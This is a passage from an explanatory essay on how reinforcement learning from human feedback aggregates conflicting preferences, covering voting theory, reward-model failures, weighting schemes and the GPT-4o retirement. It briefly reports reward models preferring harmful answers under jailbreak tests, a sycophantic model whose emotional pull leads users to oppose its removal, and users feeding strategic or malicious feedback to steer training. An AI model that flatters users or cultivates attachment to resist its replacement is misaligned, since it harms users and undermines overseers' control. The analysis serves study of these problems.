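Near-duplicate answers, which voting theorists call clones, also affect the scores. Suppose the model had written four versions of the blue answer that differed only in wording, so that the neighbours chose between them at random. Each of the six answers would then face 25 judgments. Red would win 13 and each blue version would win 13.5 on average, so blue would overtake red even though nobody had changed their mind.

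Language models often give the same answer in different words, as in Zhang and colleagues' example of four secular replies to a grieving person. If such replies are over-represented in the comparisons, their number affects the result. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives an answer less weight the more similar answers there are, so four rewordings together count for about as much as one answer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who developed the correction, proved that it keeps the scores stable when near-duplicates are added. The company still has to choose how to measure similarity, and people may disagree about whether two replies make the same point.

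### When the model overrules everyone

One of the least demanding requirements for a voting rule is that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the result should rank the first above the second. Economists call this Pareto optimality. The Borda rule satisfies it, and so does a reward model that can give each answer any score.

A real reward model can't do that, because it calculates every score from the same parameters, which let it score answers that nobody has judged. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple version in which a list of numbers describes each answer and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. It assumes that each person's preferences also follow a weighted sum.

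A fitted Bradley–Terry model can provably rank one answer above another that everyone prefers, and so can a wide family of similar models. The fitted model can also fail to reproduce a ranking that a majority supports on every pair of answers, even when some choice of weights would have produced it.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the problem with an example involving only one person. Suppose the two numbers stand for warmth and accuracy, and the person gives accuracy twice the weight.

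| | Warmth | Accuracy | Value to the person (half of warmth, plus accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The person slightly prefers C to B. Suppose the model's weights are limited in size. Two of the three comparisons involve A, whose advantage in both is almost entirely warmth. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the available weight on warmth, and the model ranks C below B.

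With one person there is no reason for such a limit. But when people disagree, their disagreement acts as a limit, because a large gap between two scores fits badly with the choices of everyone who preferred the lower-scoring answer. The model then gives most of its limited weight to comparisons that are common or involve large differences. It may get a small difference wrong even if everyone agrees about it.

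A more flexible model doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy found that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with parameters of limited size. They could guarantee it for weighted sums only in an idealised setting, where the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and all the differences are equally large. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both requirements, but it builds a ranking step by step instead of fitting scores in the usual way.

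These proofs show that failures are possible, but not how often they occur in large reward models. Unanimity is also rare when many people judge an answer. Hollender and Kraiczy think the requirement matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A model would clearly be wrong to prefer a reply that was both less helpful and more harmful.

### Hidden context

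Even an unrestricted reward model can mislead a company if the model lacks information that influenced people's choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information hidden context. Pooling feedback turns each person's identity into hidden context, along with everything about them that affected their choices.

Their example is an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US government programme that helps low-income students pay for college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather read about something else. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less often. The richer students save a little time, and some of the poorer ones may never find out how they could afford college.

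Suppose 80% of users are well off and each lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain 20 points. Reading about the grant then benefits users by 3.2 points on average (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1). But if everyone picks what is better for them, 80% of the choices go against including it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the reward model does rank answers by their average benefit if the hidden differences between people add the same kind of random variation to every answer. This assumption fails for the Pell Grant because people differ far more about its value than about most other content.

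They also proved that the Borda score equals the average percentile that an answer reaches in people's personal rankings. Suppose a student considers the grant information the best of 100 possible answers. It gets the top percentile from that student whether it is slightly better than the next answer or the only thing that makes college possible. Ignoring the strength of preferences can be an advantage, because it protects the majority from a few people with extreme demands, which could be dangerous to cater to. But in the Pell Grant case, it hides the most important need.

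### How much welfare a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied how large such losses can get in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. A method's distortion is the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare the method delivers, in the worst case. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible average welfare, and one with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of it.

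They assume that each person values every answer at somewhere between 0 and 1, and picks answer x over answer y with probability

sigmoid( k · (value of x − value of y) )

The number k measures how reliably people choose what they value more. If k is about 4.6, a person picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 99% of the time, but chooses almost at random between two answers of nearly equal value.

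This assumption can reverse the Pell Grant result. If the benefits are scaled so that poorer students gain 1 and richer ones lose 0.05, and k is 4.6, the poorer students choose the grant information 99% of the time. The richer ones, who hardly care, choose it 44% of the time. It wins with 55% of all choices. If the richer students had always followed their slight preference, it would have got only 20%. Pooled data show how weak a preference is only if people with weak preferences choose inconsistently, so the result depends on whether real users do this.

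Even with such choices, the data can fail to show what people value. Suppose 2.3% of people value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and all others at 0.01. With k at 4.6, every comparison between two answers splits 50:50. In comparisons with A, the few who value it almost always choose it and the rest lean very slightly against it, so the two effects cancel. A method that uses one anonymous choice per person therefore can't distinguish A from the other answers, although A's average value is 2.34 times theirs.

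Gölz and colleagues proved that, when there are many possible answers, no method using one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

D = (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

For k = 4.6, D is 2.34, so even the best method may deliver only 43% of the achievable average. For large k, D is close to k/2. As k approaches 0, D approaches 1, because when people choose less consistently, their choices reveal more about how strongly they feel, provided there are enough people.

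| Method | Free to move away from the starting assistant | Required to stay close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Standard training (a reward model or DPO) | More than D and at most D²; at least about k when k is large | Can grow exponentially with k, or have no limit |

When k = 4.6, D² is about 5.5, so standard training would guarantee at least 18% of the achievable average, but only without a limit on drift.

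In the case that produces exponential losses, people mostly compare answers A and B with a third answer, C, which they like better. The starting assistant almost never gives C, and the limit on drift keeps it from learning to do so. It therefore has to choose between A and B, but their scores mainly reflect how each did against C. If a tiny minority love B, B can win slightly more of its comparisons with C than A does, and the assistant then gives B to everyone, although A is far better on average. If the company's choice of one answer in a pair also depends on the other, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

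This case depends on a mismatch between the answers people compared and those the starting assistant gives. The mismatch is probably smaller with live users, because they react to answers the deployed assistant gave them. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly standard training can do without a mismatch, beyond the lower limits in the middle column.

The same mathematics applies to public rankings of language models. Chatbot Arena fits the Bradley–Terry formula to visitors' choices between models, so the top-ranked model may not be the one that serves visitors best on average.

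### Training on the comparisons themselves

In Nash learning from human feedback, the method with the best guarantee, the company trains a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, rather than to give each answer a single score. The assistant then plays a game against versions of itself, in which each side is trained to write answers that people prefer to the other's. Training continues until neither side can improve. The method is named after the mathematician John Nash, whose idea of equilibrium describes this end point.

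For a single prompt and no limit on drift, the result is a maximal lottery, a way of choosing answers at random so that people prefer its answers at least half of the time to those chosen any other way. If there is a majority winner, the lottery always picks it, so the neighbours would get blue. When majorities go in a circle, as with the three people ranking A, B and C, the lottery picks each answer a third of the time. Standard training has to rank such answers from best to worst, even though the majorities have no such order.

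The guarantee follows from the game. If people choose an assistant's answers at least half of the time against every rival, they also do so against the rival with the highest average value, even though nobody knows which one that is. The assistant's average value can then be lower than the best by at most a factor of D.

Nash learning also has weaknesses. Exact copies of an answer don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can, no matter how similar they are. Distortion concerns only average welfare, so an assistant could have low distortion and still serve some groups badly. Gölz and colleagues therefore call high average welfare necessary but not sufficient.

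### Recovering strength of feeling

When each person makes only one choice, the pooled results look the same whether people waver or hold firmly opposed views, as the warm and blunt answers to the panicking speaker showed. A company could tell the two cases apart by asking each person twice and recording who made which choice. Each person's two choices would match about half the time if nobody cared, and nearly always if people were split into two strong camps. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences are distributed.

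Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, try to recover the average preference without tracking anyone. They first show that standard training discounts strong preferences. For reward models that use weighted sums, and under an assumption about how the comparisons are distributed, each person's influence depends on the variance of their choices, which is p(1 − p) for someone who picks the same answer with probability p. The variance is 0.25 for a person choosing at random and 0.0099 for one who picks the same answer 99% of the time, about a twenty-fifth as much.

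Their method, the sign estimator, replaces the usual measure of fit. Standard training fits scores to the percentages, so it treats a 51% win differently from a 99% win. The sign estimator instead picks scores whose order agrees with as many individual choices as possible. If the majorities for each pair form a consistent ranking and the model can express it, the estimator finds that ranking. In the hallway example, it would be blue, red, green.

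This ranking matches the average preference if people's preferences are symmetric around the average, meaning that for everyone who likes an answer more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less by the same amount. Economists often make this assumption, but it excludes cases like the Pell Grant, in which a minority feels far more strongly than the majority.

An example from Aouad and colleagues illustrates this limit. Suppose 70% of people value an option at 1 more than the alternative, and 30% value it at 10 less. The option is worse by 2.3 on average, but it gets about 51% of the choices, so standard training picks it. The sign estimator would pick it too, because it follows the majority of choices, and these preferences are far from symmetric.

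The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people. They gave GPT-4o-mini summaries of real people's survey answers and had it estimate how likely each person was to prefer one answer to the other in 43,834 pairs. Compared with standard training, the sign estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preference from about 12% of pairs to 8%, even though the simulated preferences did not meet the symmetry assumption. But a language model supplied all the preferences, and it may make people look more alike than they are, or make them differ in ways that real people don't.

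According to Halpern and colleagues, the time someone takes to choose can reveal how strong their preference is, which the choice alone doesn't. This is probably because people decide quickly when one answer is clearly better for them and hesitate when they hardly care. A poorer student might pick the grant information at once, while a richer one might hesitate. Response time also depends on answer length, reading speed and interruptions, so a company would have to separate these effects from strength of preference. This would be difficult with ordinary users, who often see only one answer and make no timed choice.

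A company could also ask people to rate how much each answer helps them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to such ratings in the standard way recovers the average benefit, if the ratings accurately reflect how much each person benefits. But two people who benefit equally may give different ratings, and people who know how the company uses the ratings have a reason to exaggerate, a problem discussed in a later section.

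### What researchers have shown on trained models

The Borda theorem, the failures of Pareto optimality and the bounds on distortion are all proved for simplified models of training. Gölz and colleagues support their bounds only with mathematics. There is less evidence from trained reward models, and the best evidence cited here comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues.

The researchers began with an artificial problem in which they knew everyone's true benefits. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores and differed from the average benefits, as the theorem predicts. They then trained language-model-based reward models on real comparisons published by Anthropic. In half of these, people had picked the more helpful answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. When they merged the two halves without labeling them, the criterion people had used became hidden context.

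They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Training data and method | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard training | 25.1% | 68.2% |
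| Both, range of scores, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, range of scores, ranked by low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use a method that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range suggests that the people who supplied the labels disagreed or used different criteria. Predicting a range did not by itself make the model safer, and it did somewhat worse than standard training on both measures. The improvement came from ranking answers by the low end of their ranges, which penalises answers that are good by one criterion and terrible by another.

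The method also detected the mixture without being given any information about it. In one version, the answer itself accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from helpfulness labels alone, and 77% when it learned from harmlessness labels alone. With both together, the figure fell to 53%. A company could use such a drop as a warning that its pooled feedback contains a hidden disagreement, though it would still have to find out what the disagreement was about.

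This experiment shows that hidden context can affect real reward models. It used two criteria instead of groups of users with different needs, and the researchers did not train an assistant with the resulting rewards.

Live feedback also fits the theorem's assumptions less well than this dataset does. An answer seldom gets more than one verdict, so the company never observes what share of people would prefer it to another. The reward model has to estimate that share from feedback on similar prompts by other people, who may have wanted something else. To find out which rule its reward model follows, a company could have a panel judge the same sets of answers and rate how much each answer matters to them. It could then check whether the model's ranking is closest to the ranking by Borda count, majority vote or average rating.

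## How much each person's feedback should count

In the hallway example, each of the five neighbours judged every pair of colours once, and red led with 7 wins to blue's 6 and green's 2. Suppose one of the three neighbours who want blue judges each pair three times, giving the same verdicts. That adds four wins for blue and two for red, so blue now leads with 10 wins to red's 9 and green's 2, although nobody has changed their mind.

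### What the company counts

Whether this is a mistake depends on what is supposed to count equally.

| What counts equally | Blue supporters' share of the weight | Red's score | Blue's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reaction | 71% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Each person | 60% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Each group, if red's supporters are one group and blue's another | 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Each paying customer, if one red supporter and all three blue supporters subscribe | 75% | 0.63 | 0.75 |

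The scores are Borda scores. With these preferences, blue overtakes red once its supporters hold more than two-thirds of the weight. If the active neighbour had given only twice as much feedback, red and blue would have tied at 8.

When an assistant is trained on pooled feedback, each reaction counts equally, so people who give more feedback have more influence. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove a version of this for a simplified model of training. On average, the trained assistant affects everyone's welfare as if it answered each question by picking one feedback label at random and following the preferences of the person who gave it. Someone who supplied 3% of the labels therefore has a weight of 3%, whether or not the company intended this.

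Counting paying customers makes commercial sense, because they fund the service and can leave. But a person's ability to pay is a weak indicator of how much an answer matters to them. The poorer students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant are the least likely to subscribe.

### Equal weight for each person

The usual argument for counting people equally, as with votes, is that nobody's wishes matter more because they express them more often. How much feedback someone gives may also depend on how much free time they have. Stanford's *Whose Preferences?*, a set of course slides on learning from human preferences, illustrates this with an assistant that learns from academics' past peer reviews. A professor with little teaching writes 800 words per review, while a postdoctoral researcher with a 60-hour week writes 400. If the assistant learns mainly from whoever writes most, it learns the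 style of senior people, native English speakers and those at top institutions.

The imbalance can grow, according to the slides. The assistant helps the professor more, so the professor uses it more and supplies more data. In the slides' model, a 10% advantage becomes 40% after 15 rounds. This requires quality to rise more than proportionally with data. If each extra review improved the assistant less than the one before, the gap would shrink in the same model.

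Weighting each person equally makes the results noisier. If the 900 people with one conversation a week and the 100 with 20 each give one verdict per conversation, with the same amount of random error in each verdict, the company has 2,900 verdicts. Averaging each person's verdicts and then averaging across people gives a result about as noisy as 1,105 equally weighted verdicts would. A company with millions of reactions can accept this extra noise for common questions, though perhaps not for a rare language or an unusual medical topic.

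Weighting everyone who gives feedback equally still leaves out users who don't give any, so the company would also have to correct for differences in how often people give feedback. It would also have to record who gave which feedback, which isn't necessary when all the feedback is pooled.

### More weight for heavy users

Someone who writes with the assistant six hours a day suffers more from its irritating habits than someone who asks for a recipe once a month. This is a reason to give more weight to people who use the assistant more, but not to people who simply submit more reactions. By the same argument, the active neighbour should get extra weight if she walks through the hallway more than the others do, but not because she talks about it more.

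Time spent with an assistant is also only a rough measure of what is at stake for the user. A student may ask just once how to pay for college, and the answer may matter more than a hundred evenings of role-play. Weighting feedback by use would give extra influence to the approval of people who have become dependent on the assistant. People who left after bad answers would get no weight.

If a company takes its training prompts from real conversations, the assistant gets more practice on the questions that heavy users ask. Giving heavy users this extra influence seems fair, and the company can still count each person equally when users disagree about the answers.

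### Strength of preference and Harsanyi's theorem

Counting people equally ignores how much each of them cares. The natural alternative is to add up everyone's gains and losses, and in 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that people often cite to support this.

The theorem concerns a group of people and a planner, such as a company deciding how its assistant behaves. All of them rank prospects, including gambles such as an even chance of two different answers. It has three conditions:

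1. Each person's ranking follows the axioms of expected utility. This means that we can assign a number u to every outcome so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average u.
2. The planner's ranking follows the same axioms.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the planner.

The planner must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

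The third condition implies that W can depend only on people's utilities. The first two imply that the value of a 50-50 gamble between two outcomes is halfway between their values, both for the planner and for each person. Only a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus possibly a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, has both properties.

A planner who looks only at the worst-off person has to break one of the theorem's conditions. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the theorem to justify considering only weighted sums when they define social welfare.

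But the theorem does not determine the weights. A company that counted each subscriber ten times as much as each free user would satisfy all three conditions. The conditions even allow zero or negative weights, unless the planner must also follow any user's preference that nobody else opposes.

The theorem also doesn't provide a common unit for comparing people's points. In the Pell Grant example, 20% of students each gained 20 points from reading about the grant and the richer 80% each lost 1, an average gain of 3.2. If all the richer students' numbers were multiplied by 100, those students would still make the same choices, including choices between gambles, because only the relative sizes of one person's numbers affect that person's choices. But the average gain of 3.2 would become an average loss of 76. "Equal weights" therefore have no definite meaning until someone decides how one person's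 points compare with another's.

Some philosophers and economists also reject the second condition. Suppose two patients equally need the same kidney. Tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright, but a weighted sum with equal weights gives both procedures the same score. The economist Peter Diamond made this objection in 1967.

### Whether we can compare how much people care

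Gambles can show how strong one person's preferences are relative to each other. If a neighbour is equally happy with red or a gamble with a 90% chance of blue and a 10% chance of green, then red lies nine-tenths of the way from green to blue for her. Her choice doesn't show whether the difference between green and blue matters more to her than to another neighbour.

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show whether one person's preference is stronger than another's, so any answer rests on a value judgment. John Harsanyi thought that we can make these comparisons by imagining ourselves in another person's position with that person's tastes, as we do when we decide which of two friends needs help more.

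Companies could avoid the dispute by rescaling everyone's scores so that their worst answer gets 0 and their best gets 1. With only two answers, this is the same as a majority vote. Each richer student would lose 1 if the grant information were included, and each poorer student would gain 1. Richer students outnumber poorer ones, so the grant information would lose again.

Another approach is to treat consistent choices as strong preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues in effect do this when they use the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate each person's utility from that person's own comparisons. The formula gives larger numbers to someone who always picks the shorter answer than to someone who wavers. But people can waver because they are tired or distracted, so an attentive person with a mild preference may outweigh a distracted person with a strong one. Their fitting method also pulls estimates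 towards zero, presumably most for people who made few comparisons. If so, people who give more feedback would again count for more.

I think the sceptics are right about tone and style, where a company has little evidence beyond what people choose and say. They are less convincing where other people can see the gains and losses. Anyone can see that missing a chance at thousands of dollars for college is a greater loss than spending a few seconds on unwanted reading.

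### Priority for the worst-off group

A company could instead make the assistant as good as possible for whichever group it serves worst. This requires comparing how well it serves each group, but not adding up the groups' gains and losses. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a training method.

The method fits several reward models instead of one. It assigns people to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats. Each resulting model stands for one group. The assistant then learns to maximise

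(the lowest average reward of any group) − β · (drift from the starting assistant)

If the group that likes short answers has the lowest average, training favours short answers until another group's average is equally low.

Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a minimum for the mismatch between a single reward model and what a group wants. This minimum is proportional to how distinctive the group's preferences are, multiplied by the share of feedback that comes from everyone else. It is nine times as large for a group that gives 10% of the feedback as for an equally distinctive group that gives 90%.

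The paper illustrates the problem with film reviews. The majority wanted positive reviews and cared little about length, while the minority wanted concise reviews and cared little about sentiment. After standard training, the model wrote very positive text but did not keep it short. The paper reports that its method did better than existing ones on GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu2, both now old models. The film example is an easy test, though, because a review can be both positive and short. When two groups want opposite things, no single assistant can satisfy both, and the method only changes which group loses out.

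The method also needs a zero point for each group. Suppose the company measures the change from an assistant that never mentions the Pell Grant. Including the information gives the richer students −1 and the poorer ones +20, while leaving it out gives everyone 0. Under the max-min rule, the assistant should leave it out, because the lowest result is then 0 instead of −1. If the company instead measures how well off each group is overall, the poorer students start lower, and the assistant should include it under the same rule. The company can't tell from choice data which zero is right, because adding 100 to all of one group's scores changes none of its predicted choices but can change which group appears worst off.

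Finally, the rule doesn't account for how many people each answer benefits. Suppose answer A is worth 10 to 99% of people and 4 to the other 1%, while answer B is worth 5 to everyone. The rule picks B, although A is worth nearly twice as much on average. Some people would accept this for access to emergency care, but it is harder to defend for the tone of a recipe.

### Influence in proportion to a group's size

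With proportional influence, a group that makes up 30% of users determines about 30% of the answers. The simplest way to achieve this is to pick a user at random for each question and give the answer they like best. Voting theorists call this a random dictatorship. It requires knowing everyone's favourite answer, which can't be worked out from pooled comparisons between two answers.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, found a way to approximate it. People whose favourite is answer y choose y in every comparison, so their share of the population can't exceed y's share of the choices in its worst contest. Call that upper limit u(y). The method gives each answer with probability

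u(y) / (sum of u over all answers)

In the hallway, blue gets 60% of the choices in both of its contests, so its u is 0.6. Red gets 40% against blue and 100% against green, so its u is 0.4. Green gets 0% against red, so its u is 0. The assistant would suggest blue 60% of the time and red 40%, matching the shares of neighbours who like each colour best. If the active neighbour's extra feedback counted, the split would become 71% to 29%, so she would still gain influence but would no longer decide the whole outcome.

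With more answers, the upper limits usually add up to more than 1 and the result is only roughly proportional. Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and on a 3-billion-parameter language model. Proportionality in the table is the probability of a group's favourite divided by the group's share of the population. The table gives this ratio for the group where it is lowest, and a value of 1 would be perfect.

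| Test | Proportional method: win rate | Proportionality | Standard training: win rate | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 60% | 0.49 | 78% | 0 |
| Favourite colours (simulated people) | 62% | 0.09 | 86% | 0 |
| Answers at different levels of expertise | 76% | 0.14 | 77% | 0.13 |
| Answers in different styles | 84% | 0.50 | 85% | 0.38 |

The win rate is how often people would prefer the result to a random film or, for the language model, to its answers before training. In the film test, proportionality lowered the win rate by 18 percentage points. In the last two tests, which are closer to what assistants do, it barely lowered the win rate but gained little for expertise. Another language model, GPT-4.1, made the comparisons in these two tests and judged which group each answer suited, so these tests are weak evidence about real people.

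Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee both proportional influence and the selection of every majority winner. If three of five neighbours prefer blue and the majority's choice must always win, the two who prefer red have no influence. Kim and colleagues also add a setting that gradually shifts probability towards the answer with the highest u, so a company can choose a point between proportional influence and always selecting the majority winner.

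The main weakness of proportional influence is that it doesn't match answers to the users who want them. A party with 27% of the seats in a parliament can bargain, but if 27% of users want blunt answers, all users would get one about a quarter of the time, at random, including those who want warmth. The method also considers only people's favourites, so red gets no credit for being everyone's first or second choice. And it is plainly wrong for facts. If a tenth of people thought that Jacob Zuma was still South Africa's president, the assistant should not name him in a tenth of its answers.

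### Limits on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues combine the weighted sum with protection for individuals. For each person they estimate d, how much more the person values the first of two answers than the second. If the assistant gives the first answer with probability p, the person's welfare is

average over questions of d · (p − ½)

A person's welfare is zero if the assistant serves them as well as it would by tossing a coin on every question, and negative if it serves them worse. The welfare-maximising protocol maximises the weighted sum of everyone's welfare. The harm-bounded protocol maximises the same sum while keeping each person's welfare at or above a floor that the designer sets.

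Suppose nine people each value a warm answer 1 point more than a blunt one, and a tenth values the blunt answer 4 points more. The total favours warmth by 9 to 4, so the welfare-maximising assistant is always warm. Compared with an even mix of warm and blunt answers, the nine gain 0.5 each and the tenth loses 2. If no one's score may fall below −1, the assistant can be warm at most 75% of the time. The nine then get 0.25 each, the tenth gets −1, and the total falls from 2.5 to 1.25.

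Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Here the tenth person's weight rises from 1 to 2.25, which makes the totals for warmth and bluntness equal and allows a mixture of the two. Real assistants answer many kinds of question, so the protocol can often make up for a person's loss on one kind with a gain on another. Setting the floor as high as everyone can reach gives the max-min result for individuals.

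The researchers applied these protocols to Community Alignment data from 2,387 annotators who had each made at least 20 judgments. They described every answer by 15 features and estimated how much each annotator valued each feature. Standard training, the welfare-maximising protocol and a random dictatorship (discussed in the next section because it discourages dishonesty) all left some annotators with negative welfare. The researchers charted everyone's welfare but did not report how many people were harmed.

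The harm-bounded protocol kept everyone's welfare above the floor, but raising the floor lowered average welfare. Most of that loss came from protecting a few annotators whose preferences differed sharply from the rest. When one of them left the dataset, everyone else's welfare improved because the protocol no longer had to keep that person above the floor.

Some of these few people may not really have unusual needs. The researchers estimated how much each annotator's presence helped or harmed every other annotator, then repeated the estimate on two random halves of each person's judgments. The two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39. Someone who clicked carelessly could look like a person with rare preferences and receive extra weight. I trust the finding that some people do badly under all the usual methods more than any list of who they are.

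In two other datasets, on allocating kidneys and donated food, people mostly agreed about which considerations counted in an option's favour and differed over how much. In Community Alignment, they often disagreed about whether a consideration counted for or against an option. Even there, an estimated average of about 80% of annotators sided with the majority on a question. Moderate changes in the weight given to each person's feedback would therefore probably affect mainly the questions on which annotators were more closely divided.

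### Who draws the groups

Weighting by group gives power to whoever defines the groups. Suppose each household gets equal weight. If the two red supporters in the hallway count as one household and the three blue supporters as three, blue gets 75% of the weight and wins. If the blue supporters count as one household and the red supporters as two, red wins, even though nobody's preference has changed.

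Researchers group users in different ways. Chakraborty and colleagues let an algorithm sort people by their choices, but someone has to decide how many groups it should find. Kim and colleagues define a group as everyone with the same favourite answer, so the groups change from one question to the next. Their definition avoids demographic labels, but it can't protect people who get slightly bad results on every question.

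*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) groups people by country. The researchers trained a reward model for each of seven countries in the PRISM data, including Chile, Israel and New Zealand. They left out the United States and the United Kingdom, which they treated as representing majority opinion. They kept only the choices on which a country's participants disagreed with an existing "global" reward model, and gave a choice less weight the more strongly the global model favoured the rejected answer. In the simplest version of their formula, a choice counts 37% as much if the global model scored the rejected answer 1 point higher than if it scored both answers equally, and 5% as much if the gap was 3 points.

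They did this because large disagreements may come from careless participants or from approval of harmful answers. They say they do not assume that the global model is correct. With one of the two starting models, their best version predicted 63.4% of choices on average across all the countries, compared with 62.1% for ordinary training on each country's data. On the choices where participants disagreed with the global model, that version was right only 29% of the time. The method lets a minority differ from the mainstream as long as it doesn't differ too much. Grouping by country also hides minorities within countries, just as it would hide the poorer students in the Pell Grant example.

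### The retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After protests, it restored the older model for paying users. Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* reports that free users did not get it back. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, as it had announced on 29 January.

When OpenAI (2026) announced that it was retiring GPT-4o, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It had earlier brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers liked its warmth and needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models. OpenAI said that newer models had a better personality and more ways to adjust their tone, and that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use.

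Users gave several reasons for keeping GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 social media posts about the August removal, found some form of attachment or companionship in 27% of them. One user whom Mint quotes wrote, "I owe my renewed will to live to GPT-4o." Others had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around it. Many objected mainly to having no choice.

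Users also disputed the figure of 0.1%. ABP Live's *OpenAI May Kill ChatGPT-4o For Good, & Users Are Furious About It* reports one user's argument on X that use had fallen only because GPT-5.2 had become the default and GPT-4o was behind a paywall. The point about the paywall is fair, because the figure is a share of all users, including those who couldn't select GPT-4o. If only 5% could select it, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. Even 0.1% is a large number of people, 100,000 for every 100 million daily users.

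Counting each person equally clearly supports retiring the model, but weighting people by the strength of their preferences might not. If everyone else gained 1 point each from the resources that retirement freed, the model's remaining users would have to lose more than 999 points each for their losses to outweigh the gains. Their losses could be that much larger, because the gain to an ordinary user may be too small to notice, while some of the remaining users felt that they were losing a friend. A rule that protects the worst-off would probably favour keeping the model, provided it was good for the people who wanted it.

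That last condition is doubtful. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to this model because it was so sycophantic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional closeness can lead people to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern in itself. This is a reason not to treat the strength of the protests as a measure of users' interests. The warning doesn't apply to people who had only built their work around the model, and suddenly losing a model can harm even people whose attachment to it is unhealthy.

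Unlike the neighbours, who had to agree on one colour, ChatGPT's users could have gone on using different models. OpenAI had to decide whether 0.1% of them justified the cost of running and maintaining an old model. Its announcement didn't include that cost or an estimate of how much the remaining users relied on the model, so outsiders can judge the decision only by headcount. Restoring access gave users about six months to make the transition, but they learned the end date only 15 days in advance. Longer notice would have helped those who depended on the model most, and the extra cost would have been temporary.

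Some of them were still campaigning in October 2026, when 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) ("Eight months after its removal, the campaign to save GPT-4o is still going") described a new proposal from one campaigner. He asked OpenAI to publish the model's parameters under a suitable licence, without the training data or methods, so that people could keep using it without the company having to run it. That would remove the burden on other users, but OpenAI could not change or withdraw the model if it proved harmful.

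## Dishonest and strategic feedback

The rules and weights discussed so far use the preferences people report, which can differ from their real ones. For example, a user who misses GPT-4o might give a thumbs-down to every answer from its successor, including the many she likes, because she sincerely hopes OpenAI will make the new model warmer.

### Four kinds of unreliable feedback

Her feedback is strategic, because she misreports her opinion of individual answers to get an assistant she prefers. A careless user taps a button without reading the answer. A mischievous one votes for fun, like a teenager who praises a chatbot for insulting him. A malicious user wants to hurt other people, like a fraudster who upvotes a false rumour about a company because he has bet that its shares will fall. A strategic user will stop lying if it no longer gets her a better assistant, but that won't stop someone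 who votes for fun.

Careless mistakes would do little damage if they cancelled out, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent answers in two feedback datasets lean in particular directions. They also point out that people answer questions they have no opinion on. In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people asked the same political question twice, months apart, gave essentially random answers.

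Pools of hired annotators contain all four kinds of people too, but a company can screen annotators, slip in test questions and stop paying those who fail. Almost anyone can become a user, often with several accounts. Users also choose the subject, so a user who wants to promote a rumour can type a relevant prompt, while an annotator has to wait for one.

Meta released BlenderBot 3 to the American public in 2022. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) report that crowdworkers judged 31% of a sample of users' messages to be of poor quality. Of these, 42% were rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of the whole sample. The rest had faults that need not be hostile, such as being off topic or making no sense.

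### What one user's votes can do

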